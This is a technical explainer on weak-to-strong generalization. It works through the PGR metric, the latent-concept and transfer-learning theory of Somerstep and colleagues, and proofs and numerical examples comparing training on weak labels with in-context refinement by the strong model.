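# Weak-to-strong generalization as the transfer of a latent concept

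## The weak-to-strong problem and the idea of a latent concept

Weak-to-strong generalization is the problem of training a capable student model on a less capable teacher model's answers so that the student outperforms the teacher. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, study it because people now steer language models largely by judging their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters mark the better answers, and training makes such answers more likely. This works only if the raters can tell which answers are better. A person reviewing a million lines of complex AI-written code may not know whether it follows the instructions or is safe to run.

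A line of theory that began in 2024 grew out of an experimental set-up. It starts from the idea that a capable model can infer the behaviour people want from flawed answers, then use its own skill to carry it out.

### A small model in place of the human

Researchers who want to prepare for models far beyond human ability need something to test today. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI proposed a stand-in. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the human's part to a small language model. They first fine-tuned the small model, that is, trained it further, on correct answers to some task. This is the weak model, and its predictions on fresh questions are the weak labels. They then fine-tuned a much larger pre-trained model, the strong model, on the weak labels alone. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how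 well it could do with perfect supervision. The score that sums up the comparison is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the flaws in the labels.

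The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than a fifth of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were near each other in size. Results were poorest on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer, and students usually recovered about 10%. This result is especially important because reward modelling is the task closest to actual alignment work.

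Weak-to-strong generalization is surprising because the training objective rewards the student for copying its teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels only need to elicit what the student has already learned. For example, a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for.

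They also name two ways in which the stand-in may make the results look better than they should. Pre-training text contains a lot of competent human work, so human-level ability may be easier to draw out of today's models than superhuman ability will be out of later ones. A future model trained on human writing could also be very good at predicting human judgments, including their errors, whereas the strong models in these experiments had no special training in imitating small models.

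Later work has used newer models and methods but has not settled the matter. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters teach one with four billion to judge chat replies. The best of four earlier methods, tuned by hand, reached a PGR of 0.23, while the best method devised by AI agents reached 0.97. But when the team tried one of the agents' stronger ideas on the much larger Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise.

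### Two tests of success

Burns and colleagues say weak-to-strong generalization has occurred when the student outperforms its weak teacher. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues at the University of Michigan and IBM, 2024) also requires the student to outperform the strong model as it was before training on weak labels.

A result can pass the first test and fail the second because PGR doesn't include the untouched strong model's score. Suppose a weak model solves 40% of a set of maths problems and a strong model solves 70% before any further training. After training on the weak model's labels, the strong model solves 60%; with correct labels it would have reached 80%. The PGR is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, which looks respectable even though training on the weak labels lowered the strong model's score by ten points, towards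 the weak model's.

Somerstep and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on maths solutions from smaller models. Its accuracy often fell well below that of the unchanged version, in line with their proof that training directly on weak labels has built-in limits. They also fault Burns and colleagues at OpenAI for never comparing the student with the strong model before fine-tuning. This criticism is a little too strong, because Burns and colleagues did prompt the strong models without training them on seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples came close to full fine-tuning on many tasks. For the largest students, prompts with five weak labels matched or beat plain training on weak labels, though a modified training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions generally did better than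 either. The 2023 results therefore hinted that a strong model may gain as much from seeing weak labels in a prompt as from being trained on them.

The stricter test is more useful to anyone who already has a good model, but its difficulty depends on what the untouched model can do. A raw pre-trained model only continues text and may do badly at a task because nothing indicates what the task is, so it can be easy to beat. A finished chat model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo is much harder to beat. When the aim is to teach a new style of speaking, the test has to cover both style and accuracy. The untouched model scores badly on style but well on accuracy, so the student has to improve on style without becoming less accurate.

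### A pirate who gets the film wrong

Somerstep and colleagues explain their theory with an example of this last kind. They want a strong model to answer questions in the voice of a pirate, and they get the weak labels from Falcon-7B, a small open model that they explicitly instruct to talk like one. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film "The Left Handed Gun", Falcon-7B gets the voice right, opening with "Ahoy, me hearties!", but incorrectly names John Wayne as the actor.

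Next they ask GPT-3.5 the same question, with no instruction about pirates. The prompt also includes some other questions with Falcon-7B's answers. GPT-3.5 replies with the same "Ahoy, me hearties!" but correctly names Paul Newman. It has picked up the pirate voice from the weak labels while keeping its own knowledge of films.

The theory calls the pirate persona a latent concept, meaning an unobserved variable that determines which of its possible behaviours a model produces. It is latent because the labels, here Falcon-7B's answers, contain no statement that the right way to respond is as a pirate. A reader infers that from how the answers sound. A concept can also be a task, such as solving word problems, or a habit, such as explaining things through analogies. The persona is a convenient illustration because voice is easy to separate from accuracy. The separation is less clear in mathematics,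 where a weak model's faulty reasoning is part of the behaviour it is supposed to demonstrate.

### Language models as mixtures of concepts

To turn the example into mathematics, the theory borrows a picture of how language models respond to prompts. Suppose that a prompt consists of some worked examples followed by a new question x. The probability that the model gives the answer y is then

P(y | prompt) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) · p(k | prompt)

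The sum is over the concepts k. The first factor, p(y | x, k), is the probability of the answer under concept k, such as answering as a pirate or as the ordinary assistant. The second factor, p(k | prompt), is the model's weight on concept k given the prompt. The examples change only these weights. Before any examples, the weights are the concept prior, which for an ordinary chat model puts most of the weight on its usual personas and very little on the pirate.

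The weights shift according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. A concept's new weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the examples under that concept. Suppose the pirate starts at 1% and the ordinary assistant at 99%, and the pirate is ten times as likely as the assistant to produce each example. The pirate's weight rises to about 9% after one example, 50% after two, 91% after three, and 99.9% after five.

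Falcon-7B's mistake about John Wayne need not affect this inference. A well-informed pirate and a well-informed assistant are about equally unlikely to name the wrong actor, so the error multiplies both weights by roughly the same small number and barely changes their ratio. The inference goes wrong when the errors favour some other concept. If the model's concepts include a pirate who is careless with facts, a run of false answers is evidence for that concept.

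In-context learning is a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt, with no change to the network's numerical parameters. The account just given treats it as implicit Bayesian inference: the model behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule, though nobody programmed it to. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes this as a prominent theory of why in-context learning arises, but how well it fits real models is still disputed. The meaning of "concept" also varies. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the word for any hidden information that helps the model learn from its prompt. The work on weak-to-strong generalization uses three more specific versions.

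The Bayesian account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". Short biographies tend to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model trained on many of them can recognise the pattern. A hidden Markov model is a simple generator of such text. It moves through a series of unseen states, each of which emits words with its own probabilities. In this version of the account, the concept is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another.

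The difficulty is that prompts are unlike ordinary text. An ordinary biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unusual format removes. They assume that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in that text.

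**Task variables.** In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drop the hidden states and give each task its own concept θ. The answer is Y = f(X, θ, ε), a function of the question, the concept and random noise. They prove that a prompted model makes at least as many errors, on average, as one that works from the right concept alone, and that the two are equal only if the prompt puts all the weight on that concept. They also used a language model with under a billion parameters to pick the examples that pointed most strongly to the task's concept. Showing those examples to larger models, of up to 175 billion parameters, raised their accuracy. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the theory, since well-chosen examples could help for other reasons.

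**Mixtures of regressions.** The third version is the easiest to calculate with. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, let each concept be a linear rule, a list of coefficients w that turns an input x into a number y, plus noise with variance σ². All the examples in one prompt follow the same rule, drawn at random from a fixed list. If every rule on the list is equally likely beforehand, then after the examples

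weight of rule j ∝ exp( −(sum of rule j's squared errors on the examples) / 2σ² )

and the best prediction is the average of the rules' predictions with these weights. A rule that fits the examples badly loses its weight exponentially fast. Pathak and colleagues prove that some transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out this calculation exactly. They also trained 12-layer transformers on such data and found that, of the procedures they compared, this weighted average came closest to what the networks computed. Those were small networks that had seen only regression problems, which leaves open whether a commercial chat model does anything similar with pirates.

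Somerstep and colleagues build their main theorems on the linear form, with support from both Wang and Pathak. They use the hidden Markov version for an extension, where they describe what happens in the limit of many examples but give no explicit error bound.

### Source and target

Transfer learning, the other half of the theory, studies how to use data or a model from one setting (the source) to do well in a related setting (the target). Statisticians classify these problems by what changes between the two. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same, as when a model trained on one hospital's patients is used at another hospital whose patients are older. Under label shift, the frequency of each output changes, but the distribution of inputs for each output does not. Under posterior drift, the relation between input and output itself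 changes.

In the pirate case, the questions stay the same but the appropriate answers change, so the problem is a kind of posterior drift. If the drift were unrestricted, the problem would be hopeless, because the right answers could be anything. Somerstep and colleagues restrict it to a shift in the concept prior. Before alignment, the strong model's behaviour is a mixture of concepts with weights α₁, α₂ and so on. The behaviour they want puts all of the weight on one of those concepts, k*. What the model would say under each concept does not change. This resembles label shift in form, with the hidden concept in place of the label. The restriction requires the strong model to give k* some weight above zero before alignment, because reweighting cannot add a concept that the mixture lacks.

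| Distribution | What it stands for | In the pirate example |
|---|---|---|
| Source, P | Outputs of the strong model before alignment | GPT-3.5 in its usual voice |
| Target, Q: strong outputs | Outputs the strong model would give if it were aligned | Pirate answers with GPT-3.5's grasp of facts |
| Target, Q: weak labels | Outputs of the weak model, with the right concept and damaged content | Falcon-7B's pirate answers, John Wayne included |

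The trainer can query the source model as often as they like, but from the target they get only questions and weak labels, with no strong answers in the wanted concept.

In Somerstep and colleagues' notation, the source is the unaligned strong model, and the weak labels belong to the target side. This can be confusing, because in everyday English the weak model would be the source of the lesson, and they themselves describe their aim as transferring a concept prior from a weak model to a strong one. In the film example, the knowledge of films comes from the source, while the pirate persona and the reference to John Wayne come from the weak model.

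## Theory: why training on weak labels falls short

The most direct way to combine the strong model's knowledge with the weak model's persona is to fine-tune the strong model on the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues did. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, this fine-tuning never quite produces the wanted behaviour if the weak model's mistakes are systematic. More weak labels don't help, because the strong model learns the mistakes more precisely.

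In one example, the ordinary GPT-3.5 is asked for words that rhyme with "instruct" and gives "conduct", "construct" and "destruct". After fine-tuning on Falcon-7B's pirate answers, it opens with "Ahoy, me hearties!", writes that it will be "instructin'" the user to come up with rhymes, and gives none. One answer is weak evidence, but tests on whole sets of questions also found losses of accuracy. The theory gives a reason to expect such losses from the method itself.

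### A mixture of regressions

The simplified model uses the linear rules of Pathak and colleagues, one for each concept. A question x is a list of d numbers, each of them an independent random draw between −1 and 1, and under concept k the strong model's answer is

y = βₖ · x + noise

Here βₖ is the concept's list of coefficients, and βₖ · x means multiplying each coefficient by the matching entry of x and adding up the results. The noise has mean zero and variance σ². With the concept weights αₖ that the strong model has before alignment, its average answer to x is βˢ · x, where

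βˢ = α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + … + α_Kβ_K

The vector βˢ is the strong model's starting point. The vectors βₖ are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and any two are at right angles.

Number the concepts so that the wanted one comes first. The target is then β₁ alone.

Somerstep and colleagues consider two kinds of weak model. A biased weak model uses the wrong coefficients, βʷ in place of β₁, with the same amount of noise as the strong model. A noisy weak model uses the right coefficients but adds extra noise with variance σ'². For example, Falcon-7B would be biased if it named John Wayne every time someone asked about the film. It would be noisy if it named a different actor each time and was right on average, although an average only really makes sense for numbers.

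They also restrict how the biased model can be wrong. Let c = βʷ · β₁, which measures how strongly the weak model follows the wanted rule. They assume that c lies between 0 and 1 and that βʷ is at right angles to every other concept. This means the weak model shows the wanted behaviour, perhaps too faintly, and doesn't lean towards any of the strong model's other behaviours.

The trainer has n questions with weak labels and never sees which concept produced each of the strong model's answers. The measure of success is the excess risk, the average squared gap between the learned function and the target function. Since each entry of x has mean zero and variance 1/3, the excess risk of a coefficient vector is one third of its squared distance from β₁. From here on, "error" means this squared distance, which is easier to work with.

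### Where weak-label training ends up

Fine-tuning on weak labels becomes the following problem: choose the β that makes

(1/n) · Σᵢ (y'ᵢ − β · xᵢ)² + (η/2) · ‖β − βˢ‖²

as small as possible. The first part is the average squared disagreement with the weak labels y'. The second is a penalty on moving away from the strong model's starting point, and η sets its strength. The penalty stands in for the fact that fine-tuning usually runs for a short time and alters only some of the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes an explicit penalty of this kind.

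The published definition has a minus sign before the penalty. That would reward the student for moving away from its starting point, and with a large enough η the expression would have no minimum. The proof uses a plus sign, which is clearly what the definition needs.

Suppose that the weak model is biased and that there are very many weak labels. The first part of the expression is then (1/3) · ‖β − βʷ‖² plus a constant, and setting the derivative to zero gives

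(2/3)(β − βʷ) + η(β − βˢ) = 0

The solution is a weighted average of the weak model and the starting point:

β = γβʷ + (1 − γ)βˢ, with γ = 2 / (2 + 3η)

Somerstep and colleagues write γ = 1 / (1 + η), which expresses η in different units. In both versions, γ is 1 with no penalty and approaches 0 as the penalty grows. With fewer labels, the estimate varies from sample to sample, but its mean is still a weighted average of βʷ and βˢ.

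So training on weak labels puts the student, on average, somewhere on the straight line between the weak model and the original strong model. Changing the penalty's strength only moves the student along that line.

### Why the two errors do not cancel

Both ends of the line miss the target because the weak model has the wrong coefficients and the strong model spreads its weight over unwanted concepts. A point in between could still match the target exactly if the errors at the two ends had opposite directions, so the proof has to rule that out.

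Subtract β₁ from the student's coefficients, and the student's error vector is γ(βʷ − β₁) + (1 − γ)(βˢ − β₁). Write E_w for the weak model's own error, ‖βʷ − β₁‖², and E_s for the strong model's error at the start, ‖βˢ − β₁‖². Squaring the length of the student's error vector gives

error = γ²E_w + (1 − γ)²E_s + 2γ(1 − γ) · (βʷ − β₁) · (βˢ − β₁)

Only the last term could be negative. Multiplying out its two brackets gives βʷ · βˢ − βʷ · β₁ − β₁ · βˢ + β₁ · β₁. Since the concepts are orthonormal and βʷ is at right angles to all but the first, these four pieces equal cα₁, c, α₁ and 1. The product is therefore

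cα₁ − c − α₁ + 1 = (1 − α₁)(1 − c)

Neither factor can be negative, because α₁ and c are both at most 1. The errors at the two ends therefore reinforce each other or, at best, are orthogonal. The student's error is then at least γ²E_w + (1 − γ)²E_s, which is at least E_wE_s / (E_w + E_s) for any γ. If both models have some error, the student does too, however many labels it gets.

This is the paper's Proposition 3.2, except that the last term of the printed formula has γ(1 − γ) where the algebra gives 2γ(1 − γ). The factor of two also appears in the exact risk formula that Li and Cai (2026) derive for a broad class of linear students in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The printed bound is still valid, because omitting half of a non-negative term only weakens a lower bound. The bound is for squared distance, and dividing every term by three gives the bound for excess risk.

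The errors don't cancel because the strong model follows the wanted rule with weight α₁, which is less than 1, and the weak model follows it with strength c, which is also less than 1 unless its mistakes lie elsewhere. An average of the two is therefore still less than 1. The strong model's unwanted concepts are only diluted, since the weak labels contain nothing that counteracts them.

The result here depends on the restriction on βʷ. Suppose the target is (1, 0), the strong model starts at (0.7, 0.3), and the weak model is at (1.3, −0.3), giving too much weight to the wanted rule and negative weight to the other. The point halfway between the two models is exactly the target. Li and Cai, who put no such restriction on the teacher's errors, note that weak labels can partly cancel a bias in the student's own learning procedure. But it would be quite a coincidence for a weak model's mistakes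 to mirror the strong model's, so it is reasonable to exclude this case.

### A two-concept example

Here is a numerical example that isn't from the paper. Suppose there are two concepts, β₁ = (1, 0) and β₂ = (0, 1), and the first is the target. The weak model is biased, with βʷ = (0.6, 0), so it follows the right rule but gives answers that are 40% too small. Its error is 0.4² = 0.16.

Suppose the strong model's concept prior is (0.7, 0.3). Its starting point is then also (0.7, 0.3), and its error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. After weak-label training, the student is at (0.7 − 0.1γ, 0.3 − 0.3γ), so its error is

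(0.3 + 0.1γ)² + (0.3 − 0.3γ)²

The student's error is smallest at γ = 0.6, where the student is at (0.64, 0.12) and the error is 0.1296 + 0.0144 = 0.144. That is better than either model alone, but most of the error remains.

Now suppose the strong model starts with a prior of (0.9, 0.1). Its initial error is only 0.02, and any training on weak labels increases this error.

| Weight on the weak model, γ | Error with prior (0.7, 0.3) | Error with prior (0.9, 0.1) |
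|---|---|---|
| 0 (untouched strong model) | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 0.148 | 0.052 |
| 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.080 |
| 0.8 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| 1 (copy of the weak model) | 0.160 | 0.160 |

In the right-hand column, the student at γ = 0.6 has half the error of its weak teacher but four times the error that the strong model had before training.

In the left-hand column, the best student passes both tests, so Proposition 3.2 shows only that the student can't reach the target, not that weak-label training is useless. How much this shortfall matters depends on where the strong model started.

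With this weak model, the best choice of penalty depends on the prior weight α₁. If α₁ is below 0.6, the trainer should drop the penalty and copy the weak model. The pirate persona presumably falls in this range, since an ordinary chat model gives it very little weight. With α₁ = 0.01, the strong model starts with an error of 1.96, and copying the weak model lowers it to 0.16 but no further. In the film example, the student learns the weak model's John Wayne answer along with its pirate voice. If α₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8, a compromise between the two models has a lower error than either. Above 0.8, the trainer should leave the strong model unchanged. A finished chat model that already solves maths problems well is probably closer to this last case.

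The right amount of training is hard to choose without correct labels. Trainers usually try several values of η and keep the one that does best on held-out questions. Here the held-out questions also have weak labels, so the student that does best on them is the one that copies the weak model, at γ = 1. With the prior of (0.9, 0.1), this procedure would pick the worst row in the table.

Li and Cai show that the difficulty isn't special to this model. They construct two situations that a trainer with unlimited questions and weak labels, but no correct answers, cannot tell apart. A student trained on a certain teacher's labels has an error 1 unit higher than the teacher's in one situation and 3 units lower in the other. The trainer could distinguish the two situations with correct labels, but the weak-to-strong problem assumes there are none.

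Even so, the weak labels in the two-concept example contain more information than weak-label training uses. The weak model at (0.6, 0) has a squared distance of 0.16 from the first concept and 1.36 from the second. Anyone who could see the two concepts separately could easily tell that the weak model was demonstrating the first, and could then use the strong model's own version of it. Refinement, in which the strong model writes new labels with the weak ones as context, is an attempt to do this without seeing the concepts.

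### When the mistakes are only noise

A noisy weak model does much less harm. Its labels are right on average, so with no penalty the student's estimate is unbiased, and random errors in different labels tend to cancel. The estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that its error goes to zero as the number of labels grows.

Training on weak labels is less efficient. With many labels, the student's excess risk is about d(σ² + σ'²)/n, compared with dσ²/n for a student trained on the strong model's own aligned answers, if those were available. If the variance of the extra noise, σ'², is three times that of the ordinary noise, σ², the trainer needs four times as many labels for the same accuracy. This is inconvenient, but a trainer who can run a small model at low cost can probably generate the additional labels.

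Keeping the penalty reintroduces the bias, because a fixed η leaves the student between its starting point and the target. The remaining error is (1 − γ)²E_s, regardless of the number of labels. To reach the target, the trainer has to weaken the penalty as the number of labels grows.

How much the theory matters in practice therefore depends largely on which kind of mistake real weak models make, and they surely make both. Some of a small model's errors come from random sampling and would average out over many answers to the same question. But a model that lacks a fact or a method will probably fail repeatedly on the same kind of question, which is closer to bias. Human supervision, the case that motivates the research, has the same mixture of errors. Adding more raters would average out careless slips but not shared misconceptions.

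### What the result depends on

In the simplified model, every concept is a linear rule, and the average of two linear rules is another linear rule. It isn't clear that language models work this way. A chat model that gives equal weight to the pirate and the ordinary assistant will sometimes answer as one and sometimes as the other, and there is no average of the two replies. The figures in the example therefore shouldn't be read as predictions of test scores.

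The same basic failure occurs in less restrictive settings. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) allow each concept to be a non-linear function of the question. Their student can itself be a mixture of concepts, and it learns from both the weak labels and the strong model's own answers, with an adjustable balance between the two. They argue that this student settles on a function that differs from the target, with an error that again combines the biases of the weak and strong models. Their proposition, as stated, doesn't rule out the two biases cancelling, as they did with the weak model at (1.3, −0.3). It is therefore safer to rely on their verbal summary that mixing two biased sources will not "generally" give a consistent estimator. They expect the same for the hidden Markov version of the theory, but this is an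 intuition they don't prove.

Separate work on distillation, the training of one model to imitate another, supports the same conclusion. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) study kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves. They consider a teacher with a fixed bias and a student that learns to match its outputs, where the two receive inputs from different distributions. They prove that the student's error can stay above a constant at any sample size, however well the trainer tunes the student. If the teacher predicts the student's errors instead of supplying the answers, the student can learn at the best possible rate. But the teacher needs some correctly labelled data to learn what those errors look like, so this remedy isn't available in the strict weak-to-strong setting.

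These curves aren't straight lines, but kernel ridge regression still responds linearly to its labels, so doubling every label doubles the fitted function. Fine-tuning a neural network doesn't have this property in general. The theorems make it plausible that a language model would inherit its teacher's systematic errors, but only experiments can show to what extent it does.

All the weak labels come from one weak model, so its systematic errors appear throughout the data. Somerstep and colleagues give this as one reason their result is more pessimistic than those of earlier work on learning from imperfect labels. Several weak models could partly correct each other if their misconceptions differed, but models trained on similar text may well share many of them. In the simplified model, if every weak model follows the wanted rule too faintly, their average does too, no matter how many are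 averaged.

The other reason they give is that the answers are continuous. In some classification problems, the inputs fall into well-separated groups, such as photographs of cats and dogs. If a teacher mislabels a tenth of the cats, a student that gives the whole group one label will go with the majority and correct the mistakes. But if a teacher's numerical answers are all 40% too small, the student has no correct majority to follow.

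Proposition 3.2 assumes that the student can take on any coefficients, including exactly those of the weak model, so nothing in the student's structure filters out the weak model's errors. This is probably the most important of the three assumptions, because replacing it with a different one can reverse the conclusion.

Li and Cai show that a linear student inherits only the teacher errors that it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, and errors of the same sizes. The sets differ only in whether the large errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. The student's error is 6 if they do and 3 if not.

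The two-concept example shows the same effect if we add a third coordinate, which the target doesn't use, and let the weak model be (0.6, 0, 0.5). The weak model's error is now 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. A student that can use all three coordinates and is trained without a penalty copies the weak model, so it has the same error. A student that can use only the first two ends up at (0.6, 0, 0), which lowers the error to 0.16 with no information beyond the weak labels. The remaining error is the part of the weak model's mistake that the student can represent, and ordinary training on weak labels doesn't remove it.

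The gains can be large when the student is limited in the right way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student trained on weak labels can sometimes learn at the best possible rate even when more data doesn't reduce its teacher's error. This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.2, which concerns a student without such limits. A large language model can express most of the mistakes a smaller one makes, which is a reason to take the pessimistic case seriously. But in a short round of fine-tuning, a model doesn't readily learn everything it can express. In this theory, what it does readily learn depends entirely on a simple pull towards the starting point.

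## Theory: why relabelling by the strong model can work

With refinement, the trainer fine-tunes the strong model on its own new answers instead of the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the strong model's error goes to zero as the number of new answers and the number of examples in the prompt grow. This holds even if the weak model's mistakes are systematic.

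Relabelling by the strong model can work for two reasons. The strong model can't reproduce most of the weak model's mistakes when it writes in its own way, and the weak labels usually contain enough evidence to identify the intended concept despite their flaws.

### The wanted behaviour must already be in the mixture

A prompt changes only the concept weights, so the strong model's average answer in the two-concept example always follows the rule (w, 1 − w), where w is the weight on the wanted concept. These points form the line segment between the wanted concept, (1, 0), and the unwanted one, (0, 1), which is the convex hull of the two concepts, the set of all their weighted averages.

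The weak model, at (0.6, 0), isn't on the segment, so the strong model cannot give answers that are all 40% too small, however many weak labels it reads. Weak-label training did not filter out this error. The weak labels can still make the strong model's answers worse, but only by moving w in the wrong direction.

The filter is useful only if the target itself is in the convex hull. In the main theorem the target is a single concept, so this is the earlier requirement that the strong model give that concept some weight before alignment. In a small synthetic test that shows why this matters, Xie and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on text from five concepts. When they prompted it with examples from five other concepts, it failed to learn from them. The condition is easy to accept for a pirate persona because ordinary text contains so much pirate talk. It is a stronger assumption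 for behaviour that no training text displays, and a trainer can't simply check whether it holds because the concepts are unobserved.

The filter doesn't depend on linear rules. In their 2025 paper, Somerstep and colleagues write the distribution of the new answers as

q_re(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

The first factor is the strong model's own answer under concept k, without the weak model's errors. The second is the weight the strong model gives to concept k after reading the weak labels, averaged over the labels it might see. These weights are treated as entries in a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier mistakes one category for another. If the strong model always recognised the right concept, the new answers would be exactly as good as those of an aligned strong model.

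### In-context refinement

The main procedure starts from a set of questions with weak labels and has four steps:

1. Choose a few of the questions, with their weak labels, as examples.
2. Put these examples in front of each remaining question.
3. Sample a new answer to each remaining question from the unaltered strong model.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the remaining questions and their new answers, without the examples.

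Somerstep and colleagues used five examples in the pirate task. They used three for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and two for MATH, a harder set, to keep the prompts short.

The strong model relabels the remaining questions without using the weak model's answers to them. For example, GPT-3.5's prompt didn't include the answer about John Wayne, so the model wasn't correcting a mistake when it named Paul Newman. The trainer therefore needs weak labels only for the examples, and can use any other suitable questions for the remaining steps, whether or not the weak model has answered them.

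Without the fine-tuning at the end, the strong model would need the examples in every prompt. Fine-tuning makes the new behaviour permanent, so the model should talk like a pirate without examples or instructions to do so.

### How flawed examples change the weights

The theorem assumes that the strong model treats the examples as independent of one another and updates its weights by Bayes' rule. After the examples, the weight on concept k is

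α̂ₖ ∝ αₖ · exp( −Σⱼ (y'ⱼ − βₖ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

This is the earlier formula for a mixture of regressions, with weak labels y' in place of correct ones. (The published assumption omits the factor 1/2σ², but the proof includes it.) The calculation does not account for the weak model's mistakes. The strong model scores each label as if it were a correct label under concept k, so none of the concepts may fit very well, but the one that fits best still gains weight.

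With two concepts, it is easiest to follow the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the right concept's weight divided by the wrong concept's. Each example adds

[ (y' − β₂ · x)² − (y' − β₁ · x)² ] / 2σ²

The noise in the labels raises both squares by the same amount on average, so it cancels. Since each entry of x has variance 1/3, the average gain per example is

( ‖βʷ − β₂‖² − ‖βʷ − β₁‖² ) / 6σ²

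For the weak model at (0.6, 0), these squared distances are 1.36 and 0.16. If σ² = 0.25, the average gain is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A perfect teacher at (1, 0) would give 2/1.5, or about 1.33. The weak model's answers are 40% too small, and its examples provide 40% less evidence. The trainer can make up for this with two-thirds more examples.

With a concept prior of (0.7, 0.3), the log-odds start at 0.85. Ten examples raise them to 8.85 on average, and at that value the wrong concept has a weight of about 0.00014. If the right concept starts with a weight of only 1%, as the pirate might, the log-odds start at −4.6. It then takes six average examples for the right concept to outweigh the wrong one, and ten to bring its weight to 97%.

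The effect on the log-odds varies a lot between individual examples, however. On the question x = (1, −1), the right concept predicts 1, the wrong one predicts −1, and the weak model's answer, without noise, is 0.6. This adds 4.8 to the log-odds. On (1, 1), both concepts predict 1, so the label leaves the log-odds unchanged. On (1, 0.6), the right concept predicts 1 and the wrong one predicts 0.6. The weak model's noiseless answer is also 0.6, so this example lowers the log-odds by 0.32.

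Because of this variation and the noise, roughly one in twenty sets of ten examples leaves the wrong concept ahead. The published procedure uses the same examples for every question, so a bad set spoils all the new answers. The squared distance from the target, averaged over possible sets, is roughly 0.08 with ten examples and 0.02 with twenty. The best student trained directly on the weak labels had an error of 0.144. Refinement is better in this example, but its advantage is smaller than an error of 0.00014 would give.

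Choosing the examples carefully should therefore help. Wang and colleagues do this by adding a few new tokens to a small model's vocabulary to stand for a task. They train only the numerical representations of these tokens, on labelled data, and then pick the examples after which the model gives these tokens the highest probability. They score each example separately, which is valid if the examples are independent and every concept is equally likely beforehand, because the evidence from each example then multiplies. In the weak-to-strong setting, the tokens would have to be trained on weak labels, so they might also represent the weak model's mistakes, not just the intended concept.

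### The error bound

Theorem 4.3 of Somerstep and colleagues turns this reasoning into a bound. Let n_re be the number of new answers and n_ICL the number of examples in the prompt. Up to constant factors, the student's expected excess risk is at most

dσ²/n_re + Σ (αₖ/αₖ*) · exp( −n_ICL · ρ )

where the sum is over the unwanted concepts k. With c = βₖ* · βʷ as before, the rate ρ is

- c²/36σ² for a biased weak model
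- 1/16(σ² + σ'²), with the whole bracket in the denominator, for a noisy one

The term dσ²/n_re comes from the finite number of new answers and matches the earlier figure for a student trained on an aligned strong model's own answers. It doesn't depend on the weak model's mistakes, and the trainer can reduce it by having the strong model answer more questions.

The exponential term covers the weight left on the wrong concepts. If the wanted concept starts with little weight, the ratio αₖ/αₖ* is large, but a modest number of extra examples offsets it. A weaker teacher lowers the rate. Halving c quadruples the number of examples the bound requires, although it only halves the average gain in log-odds.

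The extra noise of a noisy teacher affects the rate differently, by making the evidence more variable. It doesn't reduce the average evidence, since it raises both squared errors equally. The strong model is still calibrated to noise of variance σ², so a misleading label shifts its inference too much. The number of examples needed for the same bound grows in proportion to σ² + σ'², as the number of labels did in direct training.

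In the two-concept example, ρ is 0.36/9 = 0.04. At 100 examples, the exponential term is (0.3/0.7) · e⁻⁴, or about 0.008 ignoring constants. This is far looser than we would expect from the average log-odds, which would have grown by 80. Part of the gap is expected, because the theorem bounds an average over all sets of examples, and unlucky sets account for most of that average. But the bound is also loose for the average itself, which is actually below 0.0001 at 100 examples.

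With five examples, the number used in the pirate experiments, the same term is 0.35. The wrong concept started with a weight of only 0.3, so the bound guarantees nothing at this sample size. The theorem supports the claim that refinement can work in principle more strongly than the claim that a handful of examples is enough.

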